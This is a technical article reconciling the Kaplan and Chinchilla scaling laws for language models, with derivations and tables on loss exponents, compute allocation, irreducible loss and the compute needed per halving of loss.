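DeepSeek's 2024 report, *DeepSeek LLM*, proposed data quality as another explanation. The company measured the allocation exponent on several datasets and found values near Chinchilla's on its main one, but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which it attributed to the quality of the text. If cleaner data favors using more of the compute budget for model size, Kaplan and Chinchilla may have disagreed partly because they used different data.

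Porian and colleagues used the same dataset, OpenWebText2, and got an exponent of 0.518. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated text, since the dataset is small for the compute budgets involved. Some of their own larger runs may also have repeated text up to four times because of a software problem, but they cite research that found little harm from that much repetition.

Their comparison of the two datasets is stronger evidence than the conjecture. The exponents for OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb were within 0.03 of each other at every stage of the corrections, while the corrections together lowered both by about 0.34. Hoffmann and colleagues also found similar exponents for web text and computer code, and concluded that the choice of dataset does not matter as long as training does not repeat the data. Even if better data entirely explains why DeepSeek's exponent is 0.578 rather than 0.50,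 that increase is only about a third of the difference between 0.50 and 0.73.

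## Why the loss exponents differ threefold

Kaplan's loss exponent is 0.050 and Chinchilla's is 0.155 or 0.178. Most of the difference arises because Kaplan's exponent describes total loss, while Chinchilla's describes reducible loss. A smaller part comes from how Kaplan's team counted compute, and some of it still has no good explanation. The corrections that lower Kaplan's allocation exponent to about 0.50 do not make the loss exponents agree.

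### Why a better split barely changes the slope

The loss exponent describes how the lowest achievable loss changes with compute. At a fixed compute budget, loss changes slowly with model size near the minimum, so a sizeable error in dividing compute between model size and data hardly affects loss. Suppose the corrected Chinchilla law is true, but a developer follows Kaplan's rule, N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73, and treats N as total parameters.

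| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss with the best split | Loss with Kaplan's split |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.490 | 3.515 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.927 | 2.927 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.553 | 2.566 |
| 10²¹ | 2.305 | 2.338 |

On logarithmic axes, the average slope from the first row to the last is 0.060 with the best split and 0.059 with Kaplan's. Correcting the allocation therefore changes the exponent by about 0.001, but the exponents differ by more than 0.1.

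The split matters much more at large budgets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* divides the compute used under Kaplan's rule by the compute that the best split would need for the same loss. Under the corrected law, this ratio is 1.4 at 10²¹ FLOPs and nearly 8 at 10²⁴. If developers followed the rule indefinitely, the shortage of data would dominate and reducible loss would fall only as C^−0.099. This inefficiency comes from extrapolating the rule and did not affect the losses that Kaplan's team measured.

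The same holds for trained models. Porian and colleagues plotted the lowest loss at each compute budget for every stage of their corrections. Their reproduction of Kaplan's setup has an allocation exponent of 0.835 and their fully corrected setup has 0.497, yet the two loss curves nearly overlap.

The curves overlap because two errors in the reproduced setup roughly cancel. Its long warmup and untuned settings raised the loss of small runs, by up to 0.5 nats each. Leaving out the output layer understated the compute of those same runs, so each loss appeared to need less compute than it did. For a model with 10 million parameters, the compute was understated 5.6-fold. At a slope of 0.08, that is equivalent to about 15 percent of the loss, or 0.7 nats at a loss of 5. Both errors shrink as compute increases, so the curves stay close together. Porian and colleagues say the cancellation may be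 a coincidence.

### The local slope of total loss

With the best split, the Chinchilla law becomes L = E + kC^−γ. To compare it with a pure power law, we need the slope of log L against log C. Differentiating gives

dL/dC = −γkC^(−γ−1) = −γ(L − E)/C.

Multiplying by −C/L turns this into the percentage fall in total loss for each 1 percent increase in compute:

local slope = γ(L − E)/L.

The local slope is therefore γ times the share of the loss that is still reducible. It is close to γ when L is far above E, and half of γ when L is twice E. The slope shrinks towards zero as L approaches E, even though the reducible loss keeps falling at the same proportional rate.

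The Chinchilla curve's slope equals Kaplan's 0.050 when L = γE/(γ − 0.050). This gives 2.50 nats with the original Chinchilla values and 2.53 with the corrected ones, at budgets of about 1.5 × 10²⁰ and 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At the second budget, Kaplan's law predicts 2.61 nats, so his line is close and parallel to the Chinchilla curve there. The similar loss values are partly luck, since the studies used different text and vocabularies.

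| Compute (FLOPs) | Total loss, corrected fit | Reducible share | Local slope, corrected fit | Local slope, original fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 4.34 | 58% | 0.104 | 0.092 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.49 | 48% | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 38% | 0.068 | 0.065 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 29% | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 21% | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 15% | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 7% | 0.013 | 0.017 |

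Under the corrected fit, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 34 percent. The total loss falls by 16 percent between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, but by less than 4 percent between 10²³ and 10²⁴.

A pure power law fitted over a limited range has an exponent roughly equal to the average of these local slopes. DeepMind's fixed budgets ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the average slope over that range is 0.050 under the corrected law and 0.051 under the original. This is why a pure power law fitted to Chinchilla's own results has an exponent of about 0.05.

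However, it does not fully explain Kaplan's result, because most of his runs were smaller. Porian's budgets, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly match Kaplan's. Over that range, the average slope is 0.090 under the corrected law and 0.082 under the original. Kaplan's team should have found an exponent above 0.050 and a clear bend in the curve.

### Simulating Kaplan's loss curve

Pearce and Song tested whether Kaplan's way of counting compute could account for the rest. They reused the simulated training curves from their study of the allocation exponent, which cover Kaplan's range of model sizes. They found the lowest loss at each level of non-embedding compute and fitted a pure power law to these losses. The exponent was 0.069 with the corrected Chinchilla values and 0.066 with the original ones, compared with the 0.057 that Kaplan's team found before correcting for batch size.

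Their formula for the local slope is long, but it simplifies. At the best split, a small change in model size has no effect on the loss. The gain from 1 percent more compute is therefore the same as the gain from 1 percent more tokens, which is β times the data term. Let s again be the percentage by which the total parameter count grows when N, the non-embedding count, grows by 1 percent. Then

local slope = [αsβ/(αs + β)] × (L − E)/L.

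This is the earlier identity with a smaller number in place of γ. With the corrected values, the bracketed term is 0.088 for tiny models, where s is one third, and rises to 0.178 as embeddings become a negligible share of the model.

| Non-embedding parameters | Loss | Local slope, embeddings left out | Local slope at the same loss, embeddings counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.98 | 0.066 | 0.132 |
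| 100,000 | 5.79 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1 million | 4.88 | 0.069 | 0.112 |
| 10 million | 4.08 | 0.078 | 0.099 |
| 100 million | 3.18 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| 1 billion | 2.49 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

As models grow, the reducible share of the loss falls but the term in brackets rises. The two trends nearly cancel, so the slope stays between 0.064 and 0.078 from 10,000 to 100 million parameters, and the curve looks almost straight on logarithmic axes. When embeddings are counted, the slope falls by more than 40 percent over the same range of losses.

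Pearce and Song's plots also show that a pure power law fits their simulated losses better when compute excludes embeddings, while a power law plus a constant fits better when compute includes them. Pearce and Song speculate that this is why Kaplan's team chose the pure power law.

### What the simulation leaves unexplained

Pearce and Song describe their simulated loss exponents of 0.066 to 0.069 as roughly in line with 0.057, but 0.050 is a fairer comparison. The simulated runs have no oversized batches, and Pearce and Song compared their simulated allocation exponent with 0.73, which Kaplan's team obtained after correcting for batch size. The loss exponent with the same correction is 0.050, which the simulation exceeds by about a third.

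Excluding one-layer models, as Kaplan did, does not help explain the difference, since the average slope under the corrected law is still 0.067 without them. The larger vocabulary explains a little of it. The constant ω sets the size of the embedding tables, and raising it from 47,491 to 77,000, which suits Kaplan's models, lowers the average slope over the full range from 0.067 to 0.061.

Other differences between the studies, such as the text and the tokenizer, may also matter, but Pearce and Song do not estimate how much each contributes. Another possibility is that the Chinchilla law is too steep for models much smaller than DeepMind's. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* gives some support for this, because its survey of published exponents includes a pure power law with an exponent of 0.050, fitted to losses read from one of Porian's plots. For models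 in Porian's range of sizes, the Chinchilla law implies roughly 0.07 with embeddings left out. The explanation remains tentative because the evidence is a single set of losses read from a figure.

### Porian's measured curve

Porian's team also fitted a saturating power law directly to the lowest losses in their tuned experiment. The exponent for reducible loss was about 0.1, twice Kaplan's but well below Chinchilla's.

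To check the fit, they trained a model with 901 million parameters on about 14 billion tokens, using roughly 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, three times the largest budget in the fit. They chose the model size, batch size and learning rate from their scaling laws. The model reached a loss of 2.943 nats, in line with the predicted trend. Twelve other combinations of batch size and learning rate gave losses from 2.947 to 3.050, so this loss was probably close to the best possible for that model and budget.

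Porian and colleagues found that saturating fits to the other stages of their experiment extrapolated poorly, and they suggest that a predictable loss curve is therefore a sign of well-tuned settings. The fit to the tuned runs also predicted loss well on OpenWebText2.

The exponent of 0.1 may be consistent with Chinchilla's, because a fitted exponent depends on the fitted minimum loss. The corrected Chinchilla law, which has a minimum of 1.82 nats, has a local slope of 0.068 at a loss of 2.943 nats. A law with an exponent of 0.1 and a minimum of 0.94 nats would have the same slope at that loss. Over a short range, the two laws would be hard to distinguish.

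Porian's tuned runs also had no learning-rate decay. In the experiment that used decay, the loss seemed to fall faster with compute, so an exponent measured without it is probably too low.

### The bend and the constant term

Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their curve of lowest loss against compute, which was one reason they trained larger models than Kaplan's team had. They left modeling the bend for future work.

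A saturating law predicts this kind of bend. Under the corrected fit, the local slope falls from 0.071 at DeepMind's smallest fixed budget to 0.032 at its largest. Porian's team says Kaplan reported an almost perfect straight line instead because he left the output layer out of his compute count and because his budgets were smaller, so his losses were further from the minimum.

In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss of models trained on images, video and mathematics problems. The exponents for reducible loss against compute ranged from 0.10 to 0.19. For language, they used GPT-3's results with no constant, and the exponent was 0.048. Loss therefore appeared to fall much more slowly with compute for language than for any other kind of data in the study, but only the language exponent described total loss rather than reducible loss. Chinchilla's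 exponents of 0.155 and 0.178 fall within the range for the other kinds of data.

Their smallest images, at 8 by 8 pixels, show how misleading total loss can be. The fitted law was

L = 3.13 + (C / 1.8 × 10⁻⁸)^−0.19,

with C in petaflop-days. At 1 petaflop-day, the total loss is 3.16 nats, of which only 0.034 is reducible. The local slope of total loss is 0.002, about a hundredth of the exponent for reducible loss. A pure power law fitted near that point would suggest that more compute was almost useless, yet each tenfold increase would still remove 35 percent of the reducible loss.

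That remaining loss may be worth removing. When Henighan's team retrained their image models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size, even where the original loss had almost stopped falling.

Hoffmann's team added the constant to the best-known scaling law for language models in 2022, but some later studies still omit it. Pearce and Song list studies of both kinds and recommend including a constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, includes the constant in its basic definition of a scaling law. It also warns that the slope can change from one range to another even after subtracting the constant, so a fitted law describes a particular range and may not hold elsewhere.

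### Published loss exponents compared

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* surveys published exponents and records whether each comes from a fit with a constant. The table below separates the exponents fitted with a constant from those fitted without one, and adds Porian's saturating fit.

| Models | Exponent for total loss | Exponent for reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
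| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.050 | none |
| GPT-3 | 0.048 | none |
| Chinchilla | about 0.05 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4 (read from a figure) | 0.067 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek (read from a figure) | 0.048 | none |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.050 (read from a figure) | about 0.1 |
| The survey's own runs, output layer left out | 0.043 | 0.065 |
| The survey's own runs, output layer counted | 0.048 | 0.074 |

In three more studies from 2025, on distributed training, model initialization and a newer optimizer called Muon, the exponents for total loss are between 0.048 and 0.056. The exponents for total loss are thus similar across studies, even though the studies used different text, optimizers and amounts of compute. Wherever the table lists both exponents, the one for reducible loss is 1.5 to 3 times as large as the one for total loss.

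GPT-4 provides the clearest evidence that the law should include the constant, because OpenAI's plot covers about ten orders of magnitude of compute. A pure power law explains 96 percent of the variation in the plotted losses, and adding a constant raises this to 99.99 percent. But the losses were measured on OpenAI's internal computer code, so the exponents may not apply to ordinary English.

The survey's own runs used models with 46 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on web text. They support Pearce and Song's argument about compute, since leaving the output layer out of the count lowered both exponents by about 10%. The fitted minimum loss was only about 1 nat, far below Chinchilla's, which helps explain why the exponents for reducible loss are so low. When the researchers forced the minimum close to zero, the exponent with the output layer counted fell from 0.074 to 0.048.

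One entry in the survey does not fit the pattern. The survey lists an exponent of 0.052 for Gemstones, a study of model width and depth, and labels it as coming from a fit with a constant. The label is hard to check because the survey takes this exponent from a figure and gives no value for the constant.

The survey's data also fit a formula with two power-law terms that shrink at different rates. With the output layer counted, one term has an exponent of 0.21 and fades quickly, while the other has an exponent of 0.03 and dominates at large budgets. The fitted minimum is only 0.11 nats. If this formula is right, the common exponent of 0.05 is an average over a fast early phase and a slow later one, and a minimum loss explains little of the bend. The formula fits more closely than a single power law plus a constant, but it has two more adjustable constants, so the closer fit is only weak evidence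 that it is right.

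## Orders of magnitude of compute per halving under each fit

Halving the loss that training can still remove takes about a million times as much compute under Kaplan's law and 49 to 88 times as much under Chinchilla's. Both figures follow from the fitted exponents, but Kaplan's law has no irreducible loss, so its figure is for halving the total loss, while Chinchilla's is for halving only the reducible part. Starting from the Chinchilla model's loss, halving the reducible part takes 49 times as much compute under the corrected Chinchilla law and 2.2 times as much under Kaplan's exponent.

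### The cost of one halving

With the best split of compute, both laws have the form L − E = kC^−γ, where E is zero in Kaplan's. Suppose that raising compute from C to C′ halves L − E. Dividing the law at C by the law at C′ cancels k and leaves

2 = (C′/C)^γ, so C′/C = 2^(1/γ).

Halving the reducible loss takes log₁₀(2)/γ, or about 0.301/γ, orders of magnitude of compute, which is 1/γ doublings. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the same relation for any target loss L, with the required compute growing as (L − E)^(−1/γ). For example, removing 90 percent of the reducible loss takes 1/γ orders of magnitude of compute.

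The factor by which compute must grow for each halving does not depend on the starting point or on k. It would also stay the same if a different tokenizer multiplied every loss, including E, by a constant.

| Exponent | Source | Loss that halves | Doublings of compute | Orders of magnitude | Factor | Orders for three halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | Kaplan, corrected for batch size | total | 20 | 6.02 | 1.05 million | 18.1 |
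| 0.057 | Kaplan, fixed batch size | total | 17.5 | 5.28 | 191,000 | 15.8 |
| 0.10 | Porian, tuned runs | reducible | 10 | 3.01 | 1,024 | 9.0 |
| 0.155 | Chinchilla, original fit | reducible | 6.5 | 1.94 | 88 | 5.8 |
| 0.178 | Chinchilla, corrected fit | reducible | 5.6 | 1.69 | 49 | 5.1 |

Each halving takes 4.1 to 4.3 fewer orders of magnitude of compute under the two Chinchilla fits than under Kaplan's recommended exponent of 0.050. After three halvings, the difference is between 12 and 13 orders of magnitude.

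Small exponents make these factors very sensitive to rounding. An exponent published as 0.050 could be anything from 0.0495 to 0.0505, which puts the factor between 0.91 million and 1.21 million. The highest Chinchilla exponent in the published refits, 0.199, would lower the compute needed for a halving to a factor of 33.

When compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens, halving the reducible loss in a Chinchilla fit means halving both the parameter term, A/N^α, and the data term, B/D^β. This takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters and 2^(1/β) times the tokens. Under the corrected fit of Besiroglu and colleagues, that is 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or 49 times the compute. The original fit gives 7.7 and 11.4, or 88 times the compute. Almost all of the reduction comes from needing fewer extra tokens, because the correction mainly raised β.

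The increase in compute under Kaplan's law similarly splits into increases in model size, batch size and number of steps. With the exponents Kaplan and colleagues published for each, halving the total loss requires a model 9,100 times as large, batches 27 times as large and 2.5 times as many steps. Together, these multiply compute by about 620,000, or 5.8 orders of magnitude. The figure is below a million because the three exponents combine to 0.052 rather than 0.050.

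Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) puts training compute at 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so each generation used about 70 times as much as the last. With the best split of compute between parameters and data, an increase of that size roughly halves reducible loss, cutting it by 53 percent under the corrected Chinchilla fit and 48 percent under the original. Under Kaplan's exponent, the same increase cuts total loss by 19 percent.

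Lu converts compute into years by assuming that a fixed yearly supply of power yields more computation each year as hardware, software and algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, a rate earlier researchers estimated for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, Lu's formula gives 6.3 years for a halving at an exponent of 0.178, 7.4 years at 0.155 and 25 years at 0.050. Lu's chart applies an exponent of 0.063, less than half of either Chinchilla value, to the reducible loss. At that exponent a halving takes 4.8 orders of magnitude of compute, or 20 years, so the chart makes progress look much slower than the Chinchilla fits imply.

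Smaller experiments give values between the two extremes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, subtracted a fixed minimum loss of 1.9 nats and found an exponent of 0.093, or 3.2 orders of magnitude of compute per halving. The paper puts Porian's exponents at 0.092 to 0.106, or 3.3 to 2.8 orders, and notes that DeepMind used a different tokenizer and different data from both. For LSTMs, the recurrent networks transformers replaced, the exponent was 0.067, so a halving takes 4.5 orders. Network design can therefore change how much compute every later halving takes, whereas many improvements only shift the curve by a constant factor.

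None of these studies observed many halvings. Kaplan's fit starts at about 10⁻⁵ petaflop-days, where the best models change from one layer to two and the predicted loss is 4.7 nats. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, is the optimal size at about 1.2 petaflop-days, where the predicted loss is 2.6 nats. The fitted line covers slightly less than one halving of total loss, and GPT-3 later extended the trend to about one and a half. DeepMind's nine fixed budgets cover 1.6 halvings of reducible loss under the corrected fit, and including Chinchilla's training run raises that to almost three. The figure of eighteen orders of magnitude for three halvings extrapolates far beyond what either team tested.

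### Halving total loss and halving reducible loss

One column of the table above uses total loss for Kaplan's law but reducible loss for Chinchilla's. If the loss starts at 1.974 nats, halving the total brings it to 0.987, while halving only the reducible part brings it to 1.896.

Ord's essay shows how easily the million-fold figure can be applied beyond the scaling law it comes from. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by total loss, so compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, and remarks that powers above 3 are rare in computer science. For example, he reads from Kaplan's plot that lowering the loss from 6 to 3 required raising compute from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop-days. The published formula gives 0.85 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.89 × 10⁻¹, so his reading is accurate, although the starting point lies among the one-layer networks that Kaplan's team excluded. If accuracy were one divided by reducible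 loss, the power under the Chinchilla fits would be 5.6 or 6.5.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord put the same point differently, saying that each halving of the error "that's remaining" takes a million times as much compute. This is correct under Kaplan's law, in which all the error can be removed. But if text has a minimum loss well above zero, the remaining error is the reducible loss, and the million-fold figure does not apply to it.

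Forethought's essay also argues that halving the loss takes, if anything, more compute under Chinchilla's law than under Kaplan's, because Chinchilla's curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line. Whether it takes more depends on where the halving starts. The following table gives the compute needed to halve total loss under each law, in orders of magnitude.

| Starting loss | Final loss | Kaplan's law | Corrected Chinchilla law |
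|---|---|---|---|
| 6.00 | 3.00 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3.70 | 1.85 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| 3.63 or less | 1.82 or less | 6.0 | impossible |

In the essay's example, halving the loss from 6 to 3 nats, Chinchilla's law requires an increase in compute three orders of magnitude smaller than Kaplan's does, though this extrapolates Chinchilla's law to budgets far smaller than DeepMind's. For a halving from 4 to 2, the two laws require almost exactly the same increase. If the starting loss is below 3.63 nats, twice the minimum, no amount of compute can halve it under Chinchilla's law. In that range, the essay is right that a saturating law makes halving the loss harder than any power law does. But the curve bends entirely because of the constant E, the minimum loss in Chinchilla's law.

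A fair comparison requires choosing the same starting loss and final loss for each law, then calculating the compute needed under each to get from one loss to the other.

### The same step under both laws

Chinchilla's compute budget is a natural starting point. Porian and colleagues put it at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs. For that budget, the corrected fit gives

- a total loss of 1.974 nats with the best split,
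- a minimum loss of 1.817, which leaves 0.157 of reducible loss, and
- a target of 1.896 once half of the reducible loss is gone.

Under the corrected fit, this halving takes the usual 49 times as much compute, which brings the total to 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The best use of that compute is to train a model with about 540 billion parameters on 8.9 trillion tokens.

Kaplan's exponent relates compute to the ratio of total losses, which here is 1.974/1.896, or 1.041. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 1.041^(1/0.050) = 1.041²⁰, or 2.2 times the compute, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The increase is small despite the very small exponent because the halving lowers total loss by only 4 percent.

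Kaplan's law, which seemed to need 4.3 orders of magnitude more compute per halving than Chinchilla's, now needs 1.3 orders less. The reversal also holds with Chinchilla's original, uncorrected values. The best loss at the same budget is then 1.918 and the target is 1.806, and reaching the target takes 88 times the compute under Chinchilla's law and 3.3 times under Kaplan's.

The two fits diverge further with each additional halving of the gap to the minimum loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the second and third halvings each multiply the required compute by another 49. Under Kaplan's exponent, the second multiplies it by 1.5 and the third by 1.2, because each halving removes a smaller share of the total loss. With 5.2 times Chinchilla's compute, Kaplan's exponent would give a loss of 1.817, a level the corrected law approaches but never reaches.

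The next table repeats the comparison for other starting budgets. In every row, the step removes half of the reducible loss as the corrected fit defines it, so under that fit it always takes 49 times the compute.

| Starting compute (FLOPs) | Starting loss | Target loss | Factor under Kaplan's exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 4.34 | 3.08 | 960 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.49 | 2.65 | 240 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.93 | 2.37 | 67 |
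| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 2.19 | 22 |
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 2.06 | 9.4 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 1.98 | 4.8 |
| 5.88 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 1.90 | 2.2 |

Kaplan's exponent is the more expensive one at the top of the table and the cheaper one from 10²⁰ FLOPs down. To find where they agree, note that the target is halfway between L and E, so the ratio of starting loss to target is 2L/(L + E). The costs are equal when

(2L/(L + E))²⁰ = 2^(1/γ).

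With the corrected values, the crossover is at L = 2.81 nats, at a budget of about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The original values give 2.83 nats, and Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.057 moves it to 3.0 nats. All three crossovers are above the 2.53 nats at which the local slopes of the two laws match, because the Chinchilla curve keeps flattening over the course of a halving.

The crossover falls within the range of compute that both teams explored, which helps explain how two different exponents could both fit real models. At the scale where most of the evidence lies, the two laws predict that the same improvement takes roughly the same compute. Their predictions diverge at larger scales because only the Chinchilla curve flattens.

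Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind acknowledge that they had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and no tests at intermediate scales. The factor of 49 for the next halving therefore also comes from extending a fitted curve beyond most of its data.

### Where the published curves cross

The calculation above takes only the exponent from Kaplan's law and the losses from Chinchilla's. Kaplan's full formula, L = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050 with C in petaflop-days, gives a more extreme but less reliable result.

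| Compute (FLOPs) | Kaplan's published law | Corrected Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 2.55 |
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.66 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.32 | 1.88 |

From 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs, the two curves stay within 5 percent of each other. Beyond that, one approaches zero and the other approaches 1.82. About two months after the Chinchilla paper, a reader plotted a similar pair of curves and pointed out that the laws behave alike over a certain range but have very different asymptotes. Most of the discussion had overlooked this difference and focused on the new advice on model size.

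Kaplan's curve reaches 1.817 nats, the minimum loss under the corrected Chinchilla fit, at about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, less than a third of Chinchilla's budget. Beyond that point, it predicts losses below this minimum, including 1.71 nats at Chinchilla's budget. The original Chinchilla fit has a lower minimum of 1.693 nats, which Kaplan's curve reaches at about 7.1 × 10²³ FLOPs.

The crossing is not a clean test of which law is right, because OpenAI and DeepMind measured loss on different text with different tokenizers. GPT-3's training used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, and OpenAI's fit to that family of models puts its loss at about 1.73 nats, below the corrected Chinchilla law's minimum. If the losses were in the same units, Chinchilla's law would already have failed the test.

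The crossing is sensitive to such differences. If a change of tokenizer raised every loss in Kaplan's law by 5 percent, the compute at the crossing would rise by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or 2.7. A 10 percent increase would multiply it by 6.7.

The two laws also measure compute differently. Kaplan's C is the minimum compute, which assumes training with very small batches. Training at the critical batch size takes twice as much, which would move the crossing to 3.5 × 10²³ FLOPs even if the text were identical. Absolute crossings like this one illustrate how the laws diverge, but they cannot show at what compute either law fails.

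The factor of 2.2 is more reliable because it does not use Kaplan's constant. But it assumes that Kaplan's exponent would also hold for DeepMind's text, and it depends on the value of E, which sets the size of the step.

### Kaplan's allocation on the Chinchilla surface

A developer could also accept Chinchilla's formula for loss and still divide compute as Kaplan advised. In FLOPs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* converts it, Kaplan's allocation is

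N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27.

Substituting both into the corrected law gives

L = 1.817 + 37,700 × C^−0.254 + 41 × C^−0.099.

As compute grows, the parameter term falls with exponent 0.73 × 0.348 = 0.254 and the data term with exponent 0.27 × 0.366 = 0.099. The parameter term's exponent is more than twice as large, so at large enough compute almost all of the reducible loss comes from the shortage of data.

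At Chinchilla's budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 809 billion parameters trained on only 121 billion tokens. For this split, the corrected law predicts a parameter term of 0.035 and a data term of 0.184, for a total loss of 2.036 nats, compared with 1.974 for the best split. The data term already makes up 84 percent of the reducible loss.

Once the data term dominates completely, each halving takes 0.301/0.099, or 3.05, orders of magnitude of compute. Halving the data term takes 6.7 times as many tokens, however compute is split between parameters and tokens. When tokens grow only as C^0.27, that requires about 1,100 times the compute, and most of the increase goes to parameters that no longer help much.

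The compute needed per halving approaches a limit of 3.05 orders of magnitude, but the first few halvings need somewhat less because the parameter term is still shrinking quickly. Starting from Chinchilla's budget, the first takes 2.60 orders, the second 2.85 and the third 2.97, for a total of 8.4, compared with 5.1 for three halvings under the best split. With the original fit, whose lower β makes extra data less effective, the limit is 3.9 orders per halving.

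Following Kaplan's allocation advice therefore nearly doubles the orders of magnitude of compute per halving, from 1.69 to 3.05. That is still only about half of the 6.02 in Kaplan's own law, so bad allocation cannot account for the million-fold figure.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also gives a formula for M(C), the ratio of the compute used under Kaplan's rule to the compute that the best split would need. With Chinchilla's original rounded values, it is

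M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512.

The bracket is the reducible loss under Kaplan's split. The power of 6.512 is 1/γ for the rounded fit and converts a loss into the compute the best split would need. The corrected values give a smaller penalty throughout.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Multiplier, original rounded fit | Multiplier, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1.8 | 1.4 |
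| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 5.88 × 10²³ | 14 | 6.5 |

The multiplier is close to 1 near 10¹⁹ FLOPs, where the two rules give almost the same model size. Under the corrected law, they coincide at about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, with 250 million parameters. Kaplan's rule gives models that are too small at lower budgets and too large at higher ones, so as the budget increases, the multiplier falls to 1 and then rises again.

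For budgets above roughly 10²³ FLOPs, the paper suggests a shortcut, M(C) ≈ 6.13 × 10⁻¹² × C^0.508. At 10²³ FLOPs the shortcut gives 3.0, while the full formula gives 7.3. The shortcut drops the parameter term, which is still 13 percent of the reducible loss at that budget, and raising the sum to the power of 6.5 makes the result too low by a factor of about 2.5. The two agree to within 10 percent only above about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, so the full formula is the better choice for any realistic budget.

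The paper uses the full formula for its main estimate, that improvements in algorithms had made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023, relative to LSTMs and at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. It attributes a factor of 3.7 to the move from Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's, which the corrected fit would reduce to 2.3. Both factors apply only if developers had been following Kaplan's rule, and the paper notes that for many models nobody outside the companies knows which rule they used.

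## How well the fits determine the minimum loss

Researchers have to infer the minimum loss, E, from how the loss curve bends while it is still well above E. At DeepMind's largest fixed budget, 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the best model under the corrected fit still has 0.40 nats of reducible loss. Published fits to the Chinchilla runs give values of E from 1.69 to 1.91 nats, and the compute needed to approach the minimum depends heavily on which value is right.

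### Why E trades off with the other values

Take the law for compute-optimal runs, L = E + kC^−γ. Runs in the middle of the tested range show two things clearly: the loss there, L₀, and how fast it is falling. For each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, the loss falls at the rate

m = γ(L₀ − E).

Any E below L₀ can match both L₀ and m, as long as γ = m/(L₀ − E) and k is adjusted accordingly. A higher E goes with a higher γ, because a smaller gap between L₀ and E has to shrink proportionally faster to give the same fall in loss. Only the bend in the curve distinguishes the possible values of E, and over a short range the bend may be smaller than the noise.

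A curve with a lower minimum loss can closely match the corrected Chinchilla law over DeepMind's fixed budgets, which span a 500-fold range of compute. If E is changed from 1.817 to the original 1.693, and k and γ are refitted to follow the corrected curve as closely as possible, γ is 0.152 and the two curves stay within 0.01 nats of each other across that range. The losses that Besiroglu and colleagues read from DeepMind's figure are only precise to about 0.01 nats. The curves are 0.05 nats apart at Chinchilla's budget, and the gap approaches 0.124 nats as compute grows without limit.

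The coefficients are also part of the trade-off. If β rises, the data term falls faster as tokens are added, but a larger B keeps it at about the right size within the tested range, and a larger E makes up any shortfall. For a model with 500 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, the two published fits give the following values in nats per token (rounding accounts for a difference of 0.001).

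| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Parameter term, A/N^α | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.581 | 0.458 |
| Predicted loss | 2.730 | 2.730 |

The two fits give the same total loss, but under the original fit, more data could remove 0.12 nats that are irreducible under the corrected fit.

Other data show the same trade-off. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted loss against model size for six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the constant E changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. Subtracting a guessed E and fitting a straight line to the rest doesn't solve this, because near the minimum even a small error in E is a large share of L − E.

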